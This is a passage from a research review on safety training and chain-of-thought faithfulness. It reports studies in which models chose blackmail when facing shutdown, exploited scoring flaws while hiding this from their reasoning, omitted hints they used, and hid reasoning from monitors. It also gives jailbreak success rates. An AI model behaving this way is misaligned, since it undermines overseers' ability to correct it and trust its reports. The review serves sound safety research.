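*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 safety examples that contained only a statement of refusal, only the reason for refusing, or both. All three versions complied with at most 3% of harmful requests. On XSTest's harmless requests, the model trained on refusal statements complied with 24%, the one trained on reasons with 71%, and the one trained on both with 36%. Training on reasons alone made the model better at telling harmful and harmless requests apart, and adding the refusal statement removed most of that advantage. One explanation, from *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, is that training on refusals leads models to rely on superficial features of a request.

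More detailed rules are not necessarily better. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a long list of safety rules with a short general rule illustrated by cases in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They first put each version in the prompt, then used each to write reasoning for 500 training examples. The table shows how often PAIR, a jailbreak method that keeps rewriting a request until it works, succeeded against two models from 2024.

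| Method | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety reasoning | 44% | 84% |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78% | 56% |
| Short rule and cases in the prompt | 72% | 48% |
| Trained on plain refusals | 37% | 51% |
| Trained on reasoning from detailed rules | 38% | 80% |
| Trained on reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30% | 79% |

The cases did better than the detailed rules in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. Asking Llama-3-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, to reason about safety made it much easier to jailbreak. Plain refusals protected Deepthought-8B far better than either kind of reasoning, but Jin and colleagues found that plain refusals also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. These are small models trained on few examples, so the results are weak evidence about whether detailed rules would hurt a current frontier model.

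### Explaining the reasons for the rules

A developer can also explain why each rule exists. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The earlier version was a list of principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Nolan, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) states a general preference for "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". Anthropic compares this with trusting experienced professionals to use their judgment instead of a checklist, and hopes that Claude will choose well in situations the rules didn't anticipate. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons, but tries to explain them.

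According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help. They used fictional situations where an AI agent can protect itself or its goals by acting unethically. In one, the agent works with a company's email, learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

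The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses after adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. As in deliberative alignment, they deleted these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of responses, but it discussed its ethical obligations more often in the second. In one case, it explained that changing performance data would falsify records, and it planned to object through proper channels. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

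In a third set of examples, the user faced the ethical problem rather than the AI, and the model gave considered advice in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of responses to the artificial dilemmas. The advice also improved the model's behavior more on a broader set of alignment tests. This is good evidence of transfer, because the model was trained to give advice but tested on its own actions.

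The result is weaker evidence that the reasons alone made the difference. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation for it. The "reasoning" in these examples was also an explanation addressed to the user, because the researchers had switched off Claude's private chain of thought.

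### Teaching the rules before the examples

A model can also learn about the rules from documents before it sees any examples of good behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in a small experiment that these documents can determine which value a model learns from the examples. They first trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained certain preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences and fitted either explanation. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

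They then tested the method on the kind of dilemma Kutasov and colleagues used, with only short conversations as training examples. The comparison method copies the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but not its reinforcement learning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the rules, then examples | 5% | 7% |

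Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these last results. The advantage of combining them shrank as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, and both versions almost never misbehaved. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both longer versions reduced unethical behavior compared with the rules alone, so adding explanations isn't the only way to improve on a short list.

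OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from training on documents in March 2026. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the model chose better actions than a version trained without them. When it worked as an agent, it scored no better on average than that version or one trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly.

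The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI's documents were mostly stories and articles about AIs choosing between good and bad actions, rather than explanations of the model's own rules. The researchers also deliberately left out safety training, so the model never saw examples connecting the documents to its own behavior, which Li and colleagues found necessary. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmful behavior directly.

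### Reciting rules and following them

A model trained on such material may learn to recite the rules without following them. In the o3 and o4-mini cases, for example, a model cited a rule and broke it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so a correct citation is weak evidence that the model followed the rule.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found a similar gap in small open models. They trained six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning from stronger models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each request, many requests that had drawn a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time. Inside the network, the harmful responses looked more like those of the student before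 this training, which had apparently added a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one. Choosing the response least like the earlier student's from each set of eight reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

Other evidence suggests that models learn more than the words. The cheese models applied a value to subjects that their cheese examples never mentioned. Kutasov and colleagues also tested many versions of a model trained on documents about the constitution. Versions that recalled its content better also answered open questions about values better and resorted to blackmail less often. But this is only a correlation, and training on more documents might improve all three measures for separate reasons. The same experiments also show that knowledge and character are partly separate. The models answered differently when asked what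 Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. Reinforcement learning also improved their recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions.

Mowshowitz objects that deliberative alignment is like telling a person to slow down and consult the manual of regulations, which helps only if that person already broadly agrees with what the manual is for. A model with bad aims could use the same reasoning to find a way around the rules. Li and colleagues observed something close to this in Qwen2.5-32B, which sometimes reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In their tests, the rate of such reasoning was 20% after training on the bare rules, 12% with detailed subrules and 2% with explanations of the rules.

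## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write out correct steps without using them to reach its answer. For example, when asked for 182 + 376, it could write out every column and carry even though its layers had already computed 558 directly.

This makes no difference to someone who only wants the sum, but it matters to anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning, for example to check that it judged job applications on experience. If the applicant's name produced the decision but the chain of thought mentions only experience, the supervisor will approve the decision. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reports what produced the answer.

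Researchers can test whether the written steps produce the answer by changing the steps, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes. They have done this both with the steps in training data and with the steps that trained models write.

### Mazes solved with another maze's working

Chains of thought in ordinary language are hard to check because a sentence can often mean several things. Kambhampati's group therefore used traces that a program can check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a search for the path, and the path.

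The search algorithm, A\*, keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. For a start at (1, 3) and a goal at (2, 5), *h* is 1 + 2 = 3. The trace records each cell that the search adds to the list or finishes with. A checker replays these operations and rejects the trace at the first illegal one, such as exploring a wall.

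Models trained on correct traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. One model, trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of its solutions had a valid trace. Another, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of those solutions had a valid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, about half of the correct solutions had a valid trace.

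In Valmeekam and colleagues' results, a valid trace seems to predict a correct answer quite well, although they conclude that it doesn't do so reliably. Across all five kinds of maze they tested, about 97% to 98% of responses with valid traces had a correct path, compared with 3% of the other responses for the first model and 10% for the second. Part of this difference arises because the checker also rejects a trace if the final path doesn't match the one the search found. That mismatch was the first error in about 8% of the first model's responses, so the model sometimes carried out a legal search and then gave a different path.

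Even a strong correlation can't show that the search produced the path, so the researchers also trained models on mazes that each had the search trace of a different maze but their own correct path. A model trained this way writes a well-formed search through a different maze, then a path through the given one. The table shows how often models trained on 500,000 mazes without loops found a correct path.

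| Test mazes | Trained on answers only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct ones. When the training mazes had randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% on new mazes of the same kind, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces worked less well than training on either alone. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests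 that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning.

Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. The researchers continued training the random-wall model that had learned from correct traces, rewarding correct paths whether or not the search steps were legal. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

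These small models can't have got the path from a search through the wrong maze. The extra tokens may have let the network do more computation, or the traces may have made training more effective. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The results were different for a larger, pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a 2025 model, on 50,000 mazes without loops. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 78.2% after training on answers alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. Swapped traces did worse than answers alone on four of the five kinds of maze and only 0.5 points better on the fifth. Swapped traces therefore gave no real benefit over plain answers, while correct ones sometimes helped a lot. This fits the earlier result that Qwen2.5-32B got worse when its training traces contained steps from other problems. The paper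 nevertheless describes the maze results as consistent with its main finding.

### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, removed all meaning from the steps. Their main task was to say whether a list contains three entries whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries meet this condition, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

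On lists of 12 entries, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which was close to guessing. It was right 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer. On lists of six entries, it could learn the task without the dots.

The dots help because the network can use each dot's position for computation. One position can add a pair of entries, and the next layer can check for a third entry that cancels the sum. Twelve entries make 66 pairs, which the network can handle in parallel. To check that the computations at the dots were relevant, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots.

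However, the model needed special training to use the dots. Half of the training examples showed the sums of all the pairs, in a fixed order, in place of the dots. When every example had only dots, accuracy on lists of 14 entries stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried training on working in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most solutions that people write. In eight of nine runs, the model still didn't learn to use the dots.

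The experiment therefore shows that a model can do useful computation while producing meaningless text, but not that ordinary training teaches it to. In earlier tests, filler text did not improve the answers of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had not been trained to use it.

Some newer models become slightly more accurate with filler tokens, even without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a task called two-fact addition from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, which we would expect if the network uses those positions to work on the problem.

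### Removing and corrupting steps

Researchers can also alter a trained model's chain of thought. Weiyan Shi and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, did this in 2025 with open reasoning models solving mathematics problems. According to Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the thinking steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, and removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.

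The chain as a whole may still have been useful. If a model solves a problem and then checks the result twice, removing either check usually won't change the answer. If it solves the problem by two different methods, each solution looks unnecessary as long as the other remains. Still, the finding is a reason to read chains with caution, because the text doesn't mark which steps mattered.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) corrupted steps instead of removing them. They gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to GSM8K problems and had the models finish them. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of four other players, and the corrupted solution states that 9 × 4 = 15. The models ranged from 3-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested each model on 100 problems for every kind of corruption.

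| Change to the solution | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A false calculation | Small models lost 50–60%, larger ones much less |
| Steps left out | Small models lost about 10% |
| A wrong equation attributed to the problem's author | Small models lost about 10% |
| Units changed partway through | Even medium-sized models lost more than 5% |
| Irrelevant remarks added | Models lost 0–6% |

When a small model continues from the false 15 and gets the wrong answer, the written step has clearly affected the result. The success of larger models is harder to interpret. They may have detected and corrected the mistake, which would mean that they processed the step, or they may have worked out the answer from the question without using the step. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. The researchers also supplied the solutions, and a model may process steps it generated itself differently.

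### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers can also give a model a known reason to choose an answer, then check whether its chain of thought mentions that reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Their faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

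Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. One type of hint included a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, which a supervisor would especially want to know. Claude acknowledged this hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 19%.

The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. They often wrote justifications for the wrong answer as though it were correct.

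In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planting anything in the prompt. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for models that consistently answered yes to both or no to both. At least one of the two arguments must then be wrong. They believe that a leaning towards "yes" or "no" produced the answer and that the model wrote an argument to fit it. The table shows how often this happened in roughly 4,800 pairs.

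| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the question pairs, with about two contradictory pairs, but it failed to mention three quarters of the hints it used. A model can therefore look almost perfectly faithful on one test and poor on another. The question pairs reveal only influences strong enough to cause a contradiction, while the hint test is designed to give the model something to leave out. Neither rate measures how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use, and all of these models are now old.

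### When the steps have to carry the computation

Using a hint takes almost no work, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task needs more steps in sequence than its layers can perform. The important intermediate results then have to pass through the text, where a person or another model can read them.

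The earlier cup and rotation problems support this argument, because accuracy fell almost to chance when researchers erased the written steps or replaced them with filler. In 2025, two groups tested the argument directly on monitoring. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* with clues that took work to decode, and the models almost always showed that work in their chains of thought. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a forbidden side task hard enough to require written reasoning. Models could hide that reasoning from a monitor only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor.

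This is a good reply to the claim that written steps never matter, but it covers less than a supervisor would like. It applies only to tasks that are too hard for a model to do in a single pass, and there are fewer of those now than in 2025. Many of the behaviors people worry about, such as favoring an applicant because of a name or deciding to cheat, need so little computation that a model can do them in a single pass. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean, since a model could in principle store a result in an unusual form.

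### Whether a template can govern the reasoning

If a chain of thought doesn't show the right procedure, a supervisor could try to impose one with a reasoning template. With a reasoning model, the template can apply to the chain of thought or only to the response that follows it. If it applies only to the response, the model may fill it in correctly after reasoning in some other way.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured how well models follow instructions about how to write their chains of thought. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an established benchmark with an instruction such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence.

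Frontier models followed these instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their reasoning traces, far less often than they followed instructions about their answers. The models often remarked in their chains of thought that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures. Larger open models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but compliance declined as models reasoned for longer. In one version of Olmo-3-7B, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

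OpenAI treats this as good news, since a model that can't avoid a keyword in its reasoning probably can't hide a plan from a monitor either. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to impose a template, but it is only indirect evidence, because the experiments didn't ask models to organize their private reasoning around a list of useful steps. Writing in lowercase doesn't help a model solve a problem, whereas a template of useful steps might be easier to follow because it supports what the model has to do anyway.

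Both limits have since begun to weaken. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues) reported that models do more without written steps when the base model predicts text better, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) similarly finds a strong correlation between how well base models predict text and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The OpenAI paper also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over the chain of thought. The earlier Olmo work found the opposite for reinforcement learning, so its effect evidently depends on how developers use it.

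The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found both trends in its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

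In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

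OpenAI had already reported that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models, according to the model's documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

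### What a supervisor can learn from a filled-in template

As models gain control over their written reasoning, templates should become easier to impose, but a completed template should become weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model that can shape its chain of thought may write the required steps whether or not it used them, which is less likely for a model without that control.

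How much this matters depends on whether the supervisor reads the template as an argument for the answer or as a report of how the model reached it. The supervisor can check an argument directly. If a model completes the certificate for comparing two patches and names a test that fails with one of them, the supervisor can run the test. If it writes a proof in Lean, a program can check every line. These checks work even if the model guessed the answer first and worked out the justification afterwards. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend such outside checks over relying on the traces.

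A model's report of its reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. Checking the arithmetic or the code won't reveal that a model chose its answer because of a professor's remark, or that it preferred one of two valid options for a reason it didn't mention. A template can include a field for outside influences, but the model can leave it blank, and even a plausible entry doesn't prove that the report is faithful.

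A supervisor can test whether a template's fields affect the conclusion by changing a finding in an early field, having the model continue, and seeing whether the conclusion changes to match. If it never does, the field probably wasn't producing the answer, although a capable model might instead have noticed that the entry was false. The supervisor can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as an applicant's name, and see whether the decision changes while the stated reasons stay the same. These tests take more work than reading the form, but they don't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning.

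Reading the chain of thought is still worthwhile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can catch far more misbehavior than monitoring only actions and outputs. A sentence that reveals misbehavior is useful evidence, although the absence of one does little to show that the model behaved well.

Developers may also be able to make chains of thought more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards chains for carrying information about the model's own output. For a single response, one can measure this as

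log *p*(output | prompt, chain) − log *p*(output | prompt)

If the chain raises the probability of the output from 0.5 to 0.9, the value is about 0.59, and if it changes nothing, the value is 0. The training improved monitoring in three models whose chains had become less informative, including one trained to evade a monitor, and in other models the training made the chain more relevant to the final answer. But a chain can predict an answer well without reporting what produced it. For example, a model that settles on an answer first and then writes a one-sided argument for it would get a high score.
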